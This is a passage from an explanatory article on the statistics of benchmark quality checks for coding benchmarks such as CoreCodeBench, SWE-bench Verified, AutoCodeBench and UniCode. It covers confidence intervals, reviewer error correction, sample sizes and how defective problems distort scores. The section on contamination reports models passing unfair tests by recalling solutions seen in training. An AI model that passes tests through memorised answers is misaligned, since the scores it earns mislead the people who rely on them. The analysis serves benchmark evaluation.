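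- One problem may have dropped out of the count, since 282 out of 359 is 78.55%. Smaller totals work too, such as 271 out of 345.

None of these would be a mistake in itself, and more than one could be true. A table of how many problems each project inspected and how many passed would settle the question.

### Confidence intervals

If the reviewers had drawn a different 360 problems, the rate would have been slightly different. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95% of samples.

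One good method for percentages is the Wilson interval. It includes every true rate that would make the observed rate unsurprising, where "unsurprising" means within 1.96 standard errors (the standard error is the typical size of the random error in a sample). For an observed rate p from n problems, with z = 1.96:

Centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

Margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

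With p = 0.7855 and n = 360, the centre is 78.2% and the margin is 4.2 points, so the interval runs from about 74% to 82.5%. To check the lower end, suppose the true rate were 74%. The standard error for a sample of 360 would be 2.3 points, and 1.96 standard errors would be 4.5 points, so the observed rate of 78.5% would be at the edge of the range that chance would usually produce.

This interval treats the 360 as a sample from an unlimited supply of similar problems. That suits someone who wants to know how well the pipeline works on these projects. Someone who only wants to use the 511 published problems has less to be uncertain about, because the reviewers have already seen most of them. If the 360 were a random sample of the 511, the standard error shrinks by this factor:

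√((511 − 360) / (511 − 1)) = 0.544

The interval then narrows to about 76% to 81%. The reviewers would have found about 77 unqualified descriptions among the 360, and the other 151 problems would contain roughly 21 to 45 more. This range is justified only if the 360 problems were sampled randomly. Otherwise, the rate for the whole set could be anywhere from 55%, if none of the uninspected problems qualified, to 85%, if all of them did.

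Fu and colleagues publish no interval for the 78.55%. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies the ACL paper, they answer yes when asked whether they reported statistics such as error bars, but the appendix they cite gives intervals only for model scores. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's score on Development problems is 67.24%, plus or minus 4.92 points.

The method in that appendix would also work for the qualification rate. It calculates a standard error for each project and then combines them, giving every project equal weight. With 30 problems from each of 12 projects, it would give a margin of at most 4.3 points, almost the same as the Wilson result.

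### Predicting the rate for a new project

An engineer who wants to run CoreCodeBench's pipeline on other software needs a wider interval than any of these, because problems from the same project resemble each other. For example, if a project's code relies on unusual conventions, GPT-4o may describe many of its functions badly. We therefore learn less about other projects from 30 problems in one project than from one problem in each of 30 projects.

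Suppose the true rates of different projects vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that most lie between about 69% and 89%. The average over 12 projects then has a standard error of about 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 points for a simple random sample of 360 problems. The margin should be 2.2 standard errors instead of 1.96, because 12 projects are too few to estimate precisely how much projects vary. The interval for the average rate across similar projects would be about 71% to 86%.

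Even this interval is only for the average rate, and a single new project could easily have a rate of 65% or 90%. The calculation also treats the 12 projects as a random selection, but Fu and colleagues chose active projects with plenty of tests. Inspecting a few problems from each of 20 more projects would narrow the interval much more than inspecting additional problems from the same 12, which would help little.

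### Weighting the projects

Taking the same number of problems from each project is a reasonable way to compare projects, but the combined rate must account for differences in project size. The July scores imply that haystack, a framework for building search and question-answering systems, supplied 98 Development problems. If reviewers inspected 30 of them, each would represent more than three problems in the benchmark, while an inspected problem from a project with 30 or fewer might represent only itself.

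To estimate the share of all 511 problems that would qualify, the makers should weight each project's rate by its size:

Weighted rate = sum over projects of (problems in the project / all problems) × (project's qualification rate)

As an invented example, suppose that 60% of haystack's descriptions qualify and 80% do in each of the other 11 projects. The plain average of the 12 rates is 78.3%, which gives haystack a weight of one twelfth. But haystack supplies 19% of the problems, so weighting each project by its share of the problems gives a rate of 76.2%.

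The two-point correction is small. It would be zero if all projects had the same rate, and it could be larger if several big projects had low rates. Readers can't calculate the correction for CoreCodeBench because Fu and colleagues do not publish qualification rates for individual projects.

A qualification rate used to estimate how much of a headline score depends on unqualified descriptions should weight projects equally, as the score does. Fu and colleagues average model scores over projects regardless of size, so a defect in open-iris affects a model's headline score about seven times as much as a defect in haystack.

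Separate rates for each project help find problem areas, but samples of 30 make them imprecise. If 24 of 30 descriptions qualify, the Wilson interval runs from 63% to 90%. Projects measured at 70% and 87% may therefore have the same true rate. With 12 projects, the highest and lowest measured rates will usually be quite far apart even if all the true rates are the same.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

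A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. Its width would be zero if the reviewers inspected all 511 problems, even if many of their verdicts were wrong. To correct for wrong verdicts, we need the reviewers' sensitivity (the share of sound problems they pass) and specificity (the share of defective problems they reject).

The problems that reviewers pass consist of sound ones they judged correctly and defective ones they missed:

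Observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies this to the 78.55%, using invented figures for the reviewers. The last column gives the share of passed problems that would be sound.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate | Sound share of passed problems |
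|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 81.7% | 98.8% |
| 95% | 80% | 78.1% | 94.4% |
| 95% | 60% | 70.1% | 84.8% |
| 85% | 80% | 90.1% | 97.5% |

In the second row, the observed rate is almost right, but only because the reviewers' two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. Among 1,000 problems, they would reject about 39 sound ones and pass about 44 defective ones. This doesn't matter to a maker who only wants the rate, but it matters to anyone who plans to use the verified subset, because that subset includes the defective problems that reviewers passed. If the subset has 283 problems, about 16 would be defective in the second row and about 43 in the third.

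Reviewers who are too strict make the published rate too low. In the last row, they reject 15% of the sound problems, and the true rate is well above the published one.

The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by a number smaller than one. In the third row, the Wilson interval of 74% to 82.5% becomes 62% to 77%. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, the reviewers pass sound and defective problems equally often, so their verdicts contain no information about quality. The formula fails in that case because it would divide by zero.

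The formula can give an impossible true rate, such as 105% when sensitivity is 75% and specificity is 95%. Reviewers who pass only 75% of sound problems could hardly have passed 78.55% of all problems, so at least one of the assumed figures must be wrong for this sample.

A test with planted faults could supply the two figures, but Fu and colleagues do not report one.

A small test leaves the true rate uncertain. Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted faults, a specificity of 70%, and other evidence puts their sensitivity at 95%. The estimated true rate is then about 75%. However, the 95% interval for specificity runs from 48% to 86%, which gives true rates from 62% to 80%, before allowing for sampling error in the 78.55%. If the reviewers had caught 70 of 100 planted faults, the range would be 70% to 77%.

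The planted faults used to test reviewers must match the definition of "sound". CoreCodeBench's reviewers scored only the problem descriptions. If a sound problem must also have fair and sufficiently strict tests, some of the planted faults should be in those tests, and the reviewers would probably miss most of them. Under that definition, their specificity would be lower, and so would the corrected rate.

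The formula also assumes that the reviewers' error rates are the same in the test as in real work. If planted faults are easier to spot than natural ones, the corrected rate will be too high.

### Samples with no defects

Fu and colleagues found no failures in two smaller checks, one for essential logic in 50 code blocks and one for mistakes in ten passing answers to Test-driven problems. A small sample can have no defects even if the whole set has a fair number.

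If a share d of all items is defective, the chance that a random sample of n contains no defects is (1 − d) to the power of n. The largest share that we cannot reasonably rule out is the one that makes this chance 5%:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A quick approximation is 3/n, which works well for samples of about 30 or more.

| Defect-free sample | 95% upper bound on the share of defects |
|---|---|
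| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The true share of code blocks without essential logic could therefore be as high as about 6%. Fu and colleagues describe the result as "100% accuracy", but the sample supports a claim of at least 94%, which is still a good result.

For the Test-driven problems, the bound is 26%. Fu and colleagues sampled only from problems that at least one model had passed, and the engineers looked only at passing answers, so the ten answers are evidence about false acceptances but not about false rejections. A problem whose tests reject every correct answer would be unlikely to enter the sample, because a model could pass it only with a wrong answer.

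The usual textbook interval fails when the observed rate p is 0% or 100%, because its margin, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is then zero. In the ACL paper's appendix, none of the 12 models solved any of the ten CoreCodeBench problems that ask for repairs to two related functions. Fu and colleagues list each score as 0.00% plus or minus 0.00 points, as though the true solve rate were known exactly. For one model, zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 26% on problems of this kind.

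The July version reports that OpenAI's o1-mini, an older model that solved every problem of this type from langchain, scored 20% on this type of problem. This is a reason to take that upper bound seriously. The Wilson interval avoids the false precision because its margin never falls to zero.

### Choosing a sample size

The number of problems to inspect depends mainly on how precise the rate needs to be. For a margin m and an expected rate p, the usual formula is:

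n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The table assumes an expected rate of 80%. If the makers don't know what rate to expect, they should use 50%, which gives the largest sample. They can inspect fewer problems if the benchmark is small. If n is the sample size before this adjustment and the benchmark has N problems, the adjusted sample size is n / (1 + (n − 1)/N).

| Margin | Very large benchmark | Benchmark of 511 problems |
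|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 55 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 167 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 293 |
| ±2 points | 1,537 | 384 |

In a very large benchmark, halving the margin of error requires about four times as many inspections. The CoreCodeBench annotators took about an hour per task. At that pace, one person would need 31 working days for 246 inspections and 192 working days for 1,537.

For a benchmark of a few hundred problems, inspecting every problem may be better than sampling. CoreCodeBench's three annotators could have inspected the remaining 151 Development problems in just over six working days. This would have eliminated sampling error and probably added more than 100 problems to the verified subset. Sampling makes more sense for a benchmark with thousands of problems, or for a first look at a pipeline that its makers still expect to change.

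Beyond a certain point, extra inspections are a poor use of reviewers' time. A sample of 246 already gives a margin of 5 points. In the earlier example, a test with 20 planted faults left the true rate uncertain by 18 points, from 62% to 80%, and a larger test narrowed that range to 7 points. With another 80 hours, the makers would learn more from 80 extra planted faults than from 80 more ordinary problems.

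The makers should choose the sample at random within each project and finalize it before anyone starts reviewing. If reviewers can swap a confusing problem for another one, the rate will be too high, since confusing problems are more likely to be defective. The simplest approach is to sample each project in proportion to its size, so that the overall rate needs no weighting. If that leaves only two or three problems from a small project, the makers can set a minimum per project, such as ten, and weight the results afterwards.

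A project with 13 problems can't supply a sample of 30. The plan should include a rule for such cases, such as inspecting every problem in the project and counting the project as 13 problems.

### Which counts to publish

A percentage with two decimal places looks precise, but readers can do more with the counts behind it. For each project, the makers should publish:

- the number of problems that were eligible for review
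- the number drawn, and the number that reviewers finished
- the number that qualified
- the number that two people reviewed independently, and how often their first verdicts differed

Anyone reporting a qualification rate should also explain what happened to problems they drew but did not count, and whether unqualified problems stayed in the benchmark. If they tested the reviewers with planted faults, they should also give those results as counts, such as "14 of 20", because a specificity of 70% is much less certain when it comes from 20 faults than from 200. They should report the overall rate with its interval, the method used to calculate it and any weights.

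The easiest way to publish most of this is a file with one row for each inspected problem, listing its identifier, its project, each reviewer's scores for readability, accuracy and completeness, and the final verdict. Fu and colleagues already release the problems that passed, so this file would mainly add the scores and the problems that failed.

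## Comparing qualification rates across benchmarks

Fu and colleagues present CoreCodeBench's qualification rate of 78.55% as far better than the 31.7% "retention rate" of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024. Both figures come from human reviewers, but the reviewers checked different parts of the problems, at different stages and under different rules.

The 31.7% is the share of tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, that passed the human review OpenAI used to build SWE-bench Verified, so it does not measure the quality of SWE-bench Verified itself. CoreCodeBench's reviewers, by contrast, saw only problems that had already been through a supervisor model and the information gain filter. Only about 38% of the candidates that reached the filter would pass both it and the human review.

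Most of the gap disappears when the rates compared are 38% and 31.7%. The comparison still isn't fair, partly because it puts CoreCodeBench at a disadvantage. The information gain filter seems to have removed mainly easy problems, so many of the discarded candidates were probably sound. The two groups of reviewers also had different rules for passing a problem.

### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

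SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The tested model receives a copy of a project and an issue, a message reporting a bug or asking for a feature, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. The tests come from the project's developers and are hidden from the model. Some fail before the developers' fix and pass after it, while others pass both before and after and check whether the model's change has broken something else.

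Such tests can be unfair to anyone who fixes the issue differently. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where a user reported that one function ignored its `copy` setting. To pass, a solution must display a deprecation warning for the setting with the exact wording that the developers chose while discussing their fix, and nobody could work out that wording from the issue.

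To find such tasks, OpenAI worked with 93 software developers who knew Python. Its own engineers first labelled 50 tasks with great care, and prospective reviewers had to pass a test based on them. The reviewers then examined 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three people labelling each one. They answered two questions:

- Does the issue specify the task well enough?
- Do the tests reject valid solutions?

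Reviewers gave each answer as a severity score from 0 to 3. A 0 or 1 meant at most a minor flaw, and a 2 or 3 meant the task should be removed. Reviewers could also flag any other major fault, such as tests that a wrong solution could easily pass.

OpenAI counted only the most severe of the three reviewers' labels, so one reviewer was enough to reject a task. It chose this rule because a single reviewer can easily miss a fault, and accepted that it would lose some good tasks. Suppose each reviewer independently catches 70% of faulty tasks and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. Under this rule, three reviewers would catch 97% of the faulty tasks but reject 27% of the sound ones.

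When OpenAI screened tasks for SWE-bench Verified, at least one reviewer found the issue badly underspecified in 38.3% of the tasks and the tests unfair in 61.1%. In all, 68.3% of the tasks failed, which left 31.7%, or about 539. OpenAI selected 500 of these, keeping as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer over an hour and choosing the rest at random.

### Putting the two reviews on the same footing

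CoreCodeBench's reviewers scored only the problem descriptions, so the closest figure for SWE-bench is the 61.7% of tasks whose issue passed review (100 − 38.3). Using this figure reduces the gap between the two benchmarks' qualification rates from 47 points to 17. But any one of three reviewers could reject a SWE-bench issue, whereas CoreCodeBench had one reviewer per description and a second person who cross-checked half the work.

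We can calculate how much this difference could matter. If the three SWE-bench reviewers always rejected the same issues, one reviewer alone would also have passed 61.7%. If they never rejected the same issue, each rejected only 12.8% on average (a third of 38.3%), and one reviewer alone would have passed 87.2%. The same reasoning in the other direction gives a range for CoreCodeBench:

| | One reviewer decides | Any of three reviewers can reject |
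|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench issues | 61.7% to 87.2% | 61.7% |
| CoreCodeBench descriptions | 78.55% | 35.7% to 78.55% |

Under either rule, the figure for one benchmark lies inside the range for the other, so we can't tell from the published rates which had better problem statements. OpenAI released all its reviewers' labels, so anyone could replace the first range with an exact figure. Narrowing the range for CoreCodeBench would take more reviews.

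As in MobileDev-Bench, reviewing the statements alone would have missed many faults. 30% of the tasks (68.3 − 38.3) had an acceptable issue but failed because of their tests or another major fault. That is about 44% of the tasks with an acceptable issue.

CoreCodeBench's tests also come from the projects' developers, but unfair tests are probably less common there because GPT-4o wrote each description from the code that the tests were meant for. A person who reports a bug on GitHub has usually not seen the fix. The 78.55% qualification rate does not test whether unfair tests are in fact less common.

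Fu and colleagues' comparison is reasonable in that benchmark users care about the quality of the problems in a benchmark, not how many candidates its makers rejected. Most of the CoreCodeBench descriptions passed their review, while most of the original SWE-bench tasks failed theirs. But the counterpart of SWE-bench Verified is CoreCodeBench's verified subset, and every problem in either set has, by definition, passed its makers' review.

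### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

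The audit confirmed serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. The percentages imply these counts:

| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on particular implementation details | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description does not mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue. This is the same fault as testing the word-count program for a helper named `count_words`. In another problem, the developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three even though the problem description covers only one.

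The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model had trouble with. But even if the other 362 problems have no faults, the 82 that were faulty by the later audit's standard make up at least 16.4% of the 500 problems that three trained reviewers had all accepted.

This could have happened even if the reviewers were careful. They rejected about 1,160 tasks in 2024. If all of those were faulty and the reviewers missed only these 82, they caught 93% of the faulty tasks. The 82 still make up a sixth of the remaining tasks because most of the original tasks were faulty, so rejecting them left a much smaller set. The reviewers caught less than 93% if some of the rejected tasks were sound, as OpenAI expected, or if any of the other 362 problems are faulty.

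A better starting pool would have left a much smaller share of faulty problems in the verified set. Suppose the same reviewers received 1,000 problems, of which 800 were sound. If they caught 93% of the 200 faulty ones, 14 would remain, or about 2% of the verified set. A high qualification rate before human review therefore helps even a benchmark maker who plans to inspect every problem.

The 2024 reviewers also had a harder job than the later ones because they had to imagine which valid solutions the tests might reject. By 2026, OpenAI could start from problems that a capable model kept failing, which is a good clue to where the unfair tests are.

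### What reviewing a problem cannot prevent

OpenAI's second reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified was contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new setting, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had information about this setting from a later version of the software.

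OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details that the models could only have learned in training. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem description.

A model may pass unfair tests by remembering what they require, and no review of a problem's text and tests can prevent that. This weakens the common argument that a problem is sound because some model has solved it. Some of the 362 unaudited problems could therefore be faulty even though o3 solved them consistently.

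A problem that has passed human review may still fail to run correctly on someone else's computers. Epoch AI's version of *SWE-bench Verified* uses only the 484 of 500 problems that the group has validated on its own infrastructure.

### Four defect rates for one benchmark

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew that advice after an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286. They formed their own opinion before looking at the automatic analysis, which reduces the risk of anchoring.

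Dan and colleagues reviewed the same tasks for their second version. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, mentions a separate audit of the full set.

| Review | What counted as a defect | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Audit in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* | The task is unsolvable | 15–24% |
| AI agents and a researcher at OpenAI | The task is broken | 27.4% (200) |
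| Engineers working with OpenAI | The task is broken | 34.1% (249) |
| Dan and colleagues | The task needs repair or removal | 65.7% (480) |

Much of the difference between the rates comes from how they are defined. Excluding tasks with a faulty grading setup or packaged environment lowers Dan and colleagues' total to 233, or 32%, between OpenAI's two figures. The lists may still contain different tasks.

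Weak tests are another source of disagreement. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the agents in only 4.1%. Someone who counts only unsolvable tasks would leave these out, because weak tests make a task easier to pass.

Changing the reviewers and definitions moves the defect rate on this one set of tasks by about 50 points, slightly more than the difference between CoreCodeBench's 78.55% and SWE-bench's 31.7%.

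### AutoCodeBench's 87.6%

Chou and colleagues had six professional annotators give a yes-or-no verdict on problems from the finished AutoCodeBench. The annotators had to assume the problem statement was entirely correct and decide whether the tests were correct and matched it. They could accept tests that missed some edge cases.

Even under this assumption, a problem could fail if a test required something that the statement did not mention. Incomplete statements were the most common fault. Some omitted the name of a class or function that the tests used, and others did not give the wording that the tests checked for in an unusual case. But annotators had no reason to reject a statement that gave away the solution, or tests that accepted wrong answers.

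The annotators also saw DeepSeek-R1's critique of each problem, which gave a verdict and a short reason on each of eight points. Chou and colleagues had already used DeepSeek-R1 as the supervisor model in the first review, with the same prompt, so a problem that passed that review would usually come with a favourable critique. If the critiques influenced the annotators, they probably raised the qualification rate.

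The 87.6% is a plain average over six programming languages:

| Language | Share judged valid |
|---|---|
| Python | 83.5% |
| Java | 86.0% |
| Go | 86.0% |
| C++ | 88.0% |
| JavaScript | 89.0% |
| Shell | 93.3% |

These six languages account for only 29% of the benchmark's 3,920 problems. The annotators checked none of the translated problems in the other 14 languages, although translation can introduce new mistakes.

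Chou and colleagues do not say, in describing the check, how many problems each percentage is based on. The Python sample must have included at least 79, because no smaller sample gives a share that rounds to 83.5%.

### UniCode's 98.2%

UniCode has the highest qualification rate of the benchmarks discussed here. In the 2026 version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues report that experts judged 98.2% of 113 problems (111) valid. The first version describes a smaller study in more detail. Five competitive programmers or algorithm engineers, each with at least five years' experience, independently rated 50 randomly chosen problems and found 98% solvable. Both versions report 92.3% agreement among raters, so Zheng and colleagues may have carried the figure over from one study to the other.

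In the first study, the raters saw each problem's statement and examples. They judged whether the statement was unambiguous and had a well-defined solution within the time and memory limits. This is a good test of the statement, and the raters were well qualified to apply it, but they did not judge the 50 hidden tests that determine a model's grade.

Zheng and colleagues checked their test-writing method separately on 80 existing problems. They describe the result, 94.5%, as the rate of correct test cases, but by the formula in the paper's first version it is the share of correct programs that pass a whole suite. The suites rejected 86% of incorrect programs. A UniCode problem with a clear statement can therefore still give a wrong grade, and the 98.2% does not include that risk.

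The qualification rate also depends on how Zheng and colleagues combined the verdicts. If five people rated each problem and any two of them agreed 92.3% of the time, the raters would have been split on 13% to 19% of the problems. If one objection had then been enough to reject a problem, as in OpenAI's 2024 review, the qualification rate would have been about 79% to 87%.

CHASE-Code, another generated benchmark, had three reported errors in 100 problems. Chance alone could explain the difference from UniCode's two in 113.

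### The case for trusting high rates

Fu and colleagues see the 78.55% qualification rate as evidence that an automatic pipeline can produce reliable problems without manual curation. To support this, they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on problems from 11 of CoreCodeBench's projects and tested it on the twelfth, skfolio. The model solved none of skfolio's 47 Development problems before training and nine afterwards.

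Training on the descriptions would probably not have helped if most of them had been wrong. But a training set can be useful even if a fifth of it is faulty, so the experiment does not confirm the exact rate. Some of the gains may also have come from the model learning how to format and complete its answers, since before training it already passed about half of the relevant tests without fully solving a single problem. After training, it solved more Test-driven problems, but its average AC Rate on them fell from 68% to 64.5%.

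Chou and colleagues argue that a benchmark can be useful without being perfect. In the six languages they checked, the best model, Claude Opus 4, solved 44.6% of the problems. Even if it failed all of the 12.4% that annotators judged invalid, 43% of the problems would be valid ones that it could not solve. They conclude that the benchmark was still hard for the models of 2025. The reasoning is sound unless the annotators missed many invalid problems, and it would hold even if they had missed twice as many as they found.

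The argument gets weaker as models improve. If a model solved 85% of the problems, the 12.4% that are invalid could account for most of its failures, and the same qualification rate would no longer be good enough.

### Which rates can be compared

The table sets out the main human checks side by side.

| Benchmark and pass rate | What reviewers judged | Stage | Reviewers | Pass rule | Were failures removed? |
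|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench: 31.7% of 1,699 | Issue and tests | Collected tasks, before human review | 93 developers, three per task | No severe label from any reviewer | Yes, to make SWE-bench Verified |
| SWE-bench Verified: 40.6% of 138 | Description and tests | After human review, only problems that o3 did not solve consistently | At least six engineers per problem | No serious fault confirmed | No, OpenAI stopped using the benchmark |
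| CoreCodeBench: 78.55% of 360 | Description, compared with the code | After the supervisor model and the information gain filter | Three annotators, with half of the work cross-checked | At least 5 of 6 points | Only from the verified subset |
| AutoCodeBench: 87.6%, six languages | Tests, compared with the statement | Finished benchmark | Six annotators, who saw a model's critique | Yes-or-no verdict, with incomplete tests allowed | None reported |
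| UniCode: 98.2% of 113 | Statement and examples | Finished benchmark | Experts (five in the first study) | Yes-or-no verdict on whether the problem is solvable | Nine, after a separate audit of unsolved problems |

No two rows match in every entry, so ranking these benchmarks by pass rate would be a mistake. UniCode's rate is 20 percentage points above CoreCodeBench's, but a CoreCodeBench description can fail for being wordy and slightly inaccurate even if a programmer could easily work from it. UniCode and AutoCodeBench are even less comparable, since one rate mainly covers the problem statements and the other the tests. P2NPCBench's rate of 95.8% is narrower still, measuring only whether rewriting a problem had changed the task.

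Comparisons within a benchmark are safer. OpenAI's agents and engineers reviewed the same 286 tasks for the same kinds of fault, so the difference between 27.4% and 34.1% shows that the engineers were stricter. AutoCodeBench's rates for its six languages are also comparable, because all six shared one set of instructions. But with 100 problems per language, the ten-point gap between Python and Shell would be only slightly larger than chance could explain. It is also the largest of 15 possible gaps between languages, which makes chance a more plausible explanation.

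The same reviewers should inspect random samples from both benchmarks, using one definition of a sound problem that covers the statement and the tests. They should see the problems in mixed order and without any model's comments. With 300 problems from each benchmark, the difference between rates of 80% and 70% would have a margin of error of about 7 points, which is small enough to show which benchmark had the higher rate. At an hour per problem, reviewing all 600 would take three people five weeks.

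## How defective problems change model scores and rankings

How much faulty problems distort a model's score depends on how often the model passes them compared with sound problems. A qualification rate only counts the faulty problems, so it does not show how large the distortion is.

### The score formula

Let d be the share of problems that are defective, a the model's pass rate on the sound problems and b its pass rate on the defective ones. Then:

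Observed score = (1 − d)a + db

With no defective problems the score would be a, so the error is:

Observed score − a = d(b − a)

Defects lower a model's score if it passes a smaller share of the defective problems than of the sound ones, and raise it if it passes a larger share. Suppose that 20% of the problems are defective and a model passes 70% of the sound ones. If the defects are missing requirements and the model passes only 10% of those problems, it scores 58%. If they are weak tests and it passes 95%, it scores 75%. With equal numbers of each, it scores 66.5%, which is close to 70% only because the two errors partly cancel out.

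For two models, the difference in scores is:

Observed gap = (1 − d)(a₁ − a₂) + d(b₁ − b₂)

Defective problems narrow the score gap between two models that pass them equally often. If 20% of the problems are defective, a ten-point lead on the sound problems becomes an eight-point lead overall. The ranking reverses only if the weaker model does better on the defective problems by a wide enough margin. For example, at the same 20% defect rate, a model that passes 80% of sound problems and 10% of defective ones scores 66%, while one that passes 75% and 40% scores 68%.

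SciCode seems to have had such reversals. When Hu and colleagues corrected it, they ran twelve models on the old and new versions. In the original, 155 of the 287 graded steps (54%) had a defect that could make a correct answer fail. If we take each model's score on the corrected version as a, the formula gives an estimate of b:

| Model | Original score | Corrected score (a) | Implied pass rate on defective steps (b) |
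|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3% | 83.7% | 13% |

Kimi K3 was two points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the original version and nine points behind on the corrected one. It apparently matched the reference solutions' unstated choices more often, whether by luck, by habit or because it had seen the answers in training. The estimates of b are rough because they rely on the assumption that a model does equally well on repaired steps and steps that were always sound, and because most of the scores come from a single run.

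### Defects among a strong model's failures

As models improve, they fail fewer sound problems, but the defective ones remain. The share of a model's failures that come from defective problems is:

d(1 − b) / (1 − observed score)

The table uses 21.45% for d, the share of inspected CoreCodeBench descriptions that did not qualify. The pass rates are invented.

| Pass rate on sound problems (a) | Pass rate on defective problems (b) | Observed score | Share of failures from defective problems |
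|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 39% | 35% |
| 80% | 0% | 63% | 58% |
| 95% | 0% | 75% | 85% |
| 95% | 35% | 82% | 78% |
| 95% | 80% | 92% | 52% |

In the third row, a model that fails one in 20 sound problems appears to fail one in four problems overall. Defective problems cause about 85% of its failures. Even a perfect model would score only 78.55%, so the benchmark can measure little further improvement.

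This is a worst case for CoreCodeBench, because many descriptions that fail its review still leave the problem solvable. For example, a description can fail with only a typing error and a redundant sentence.

The scores that Fu and colleagues publish don't show how far b is from zero. The best model on Development problems, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 68.26%, below the 78.55% ceiling. A score well above the ceiling would prove that some unqualified descriptions are usable. The pass rate on the roughly 77 problems whose descriptions the reviewers rejected would be more informative.

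We can estimate b for SWE-bench Verified from an audit in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026). The audit used Claude Opus 4.7 to read each task, its tests and records of past attempts, and to flag major and minor faults. Removing all the flagged tasks raises the leading agent's score from 79.2% to 90.8%. From the published scores, we infer that roughly 100 of the 500 tasks were removed and that the agent had passed about a third of them.

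Faults may not explain the whole difference between a pass rate of a third and one of 91%, because the flagged tasks may also be harder. Wang and colleagues checked whether their auditor was only flagging tasks that agents had failed, and found that it also flagged many that agents had passed.

Dan and colleagues observe that faulty tasks account for a growing share of agents' remaining failures, as the formula predicts. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, so it fails only about four. In the original version, 480 tasks needed repair or removal.

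### Problems with several parts

If the quality of each description is independent of the others, the chance that all of a problem's descriptions qualify falls quickly as their number grows:

| Descriptions needed | Chance that all qualify |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78.55% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 4 | 38% |

Independence is a strong assumption. If bad descriptions tend to occur together, for instance because one project is confusing, more of the multi-part problems will have no bad descriptions. In the extreme case, where a problem's descriptions are either all good or all bad, the chance that a problem has no bad descriptions stays at 78.55% however many descriptions it has.

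In SciCode, defects were spread across problems almost as widely as if they had fallen at random. Problems have about 4.5 steps on average, and 54% of steps had a defect that could cause a correct answer to be rejected. If every problem had 4.5 steps and the defects fell at random, about 97% of problems would have at least one. In fact, 58 of the 64 problems (91%) did.

A model solves a SciCode problem only if it passes every step, so one false rejection makes it fail the whole problem. After the corrections, the twelve models' scores on individual steps rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, but their scores on whole problems rose much more, from 9–27% to 69–92%.

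Fu and colleagues left CoreCodeBench's multi-function problems out of their text review because, they said, no model wrote any of the context. But by their own rules for building these problems, every multi-function Development problem has at least one function with a model-generated description, and multi-function Test-driven problems may include such functions too. Only the ten multi-function BugFix problems exclude them. The claim is therefore wrong for at least 167 problems and possibly for as many as 410 (27% of the benchmark).

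We still can't tell from the table above how many of these problems are affected. Multi-function Development problems contain 3.85 functions on average, but some of those functions are empty and have no generated description.

The reviewers approved every component of 48 of the 91 problems in the Difficult set (53%). The verified subset contains only about 55% of all Development problems, so three components chosen at random would all be in it about 17% of the time. Many of the Difficult problems may therefore have only one generated description, or they may come mainly from projects that the reviewers covered thoroughly.

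Low scores on multi-function problems are not in themselves evidence of defects, because a model's ordinary mistakes compound too. Gemini 3 Pro passes 67% of single-function Development problems. If it had the same chance with each of four functions, it would get all four right 20% of the time, and its actual score on multi-function Development problems is 18%. (The 67% already includes any failures due to bad descriptions.)

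### Checking the Difficult set against its verified subset

To test whether poor descriptions explain the low scores on the Difficult set, Fu and colleagues compared the AC Rate on all 91 problems with the rate on the 48 verified ones. Because the 91 include the 48, comparing the 48 with the other 43 is clearer. The last two columns make this comparison, assuming the published rates are plain averages over problems.

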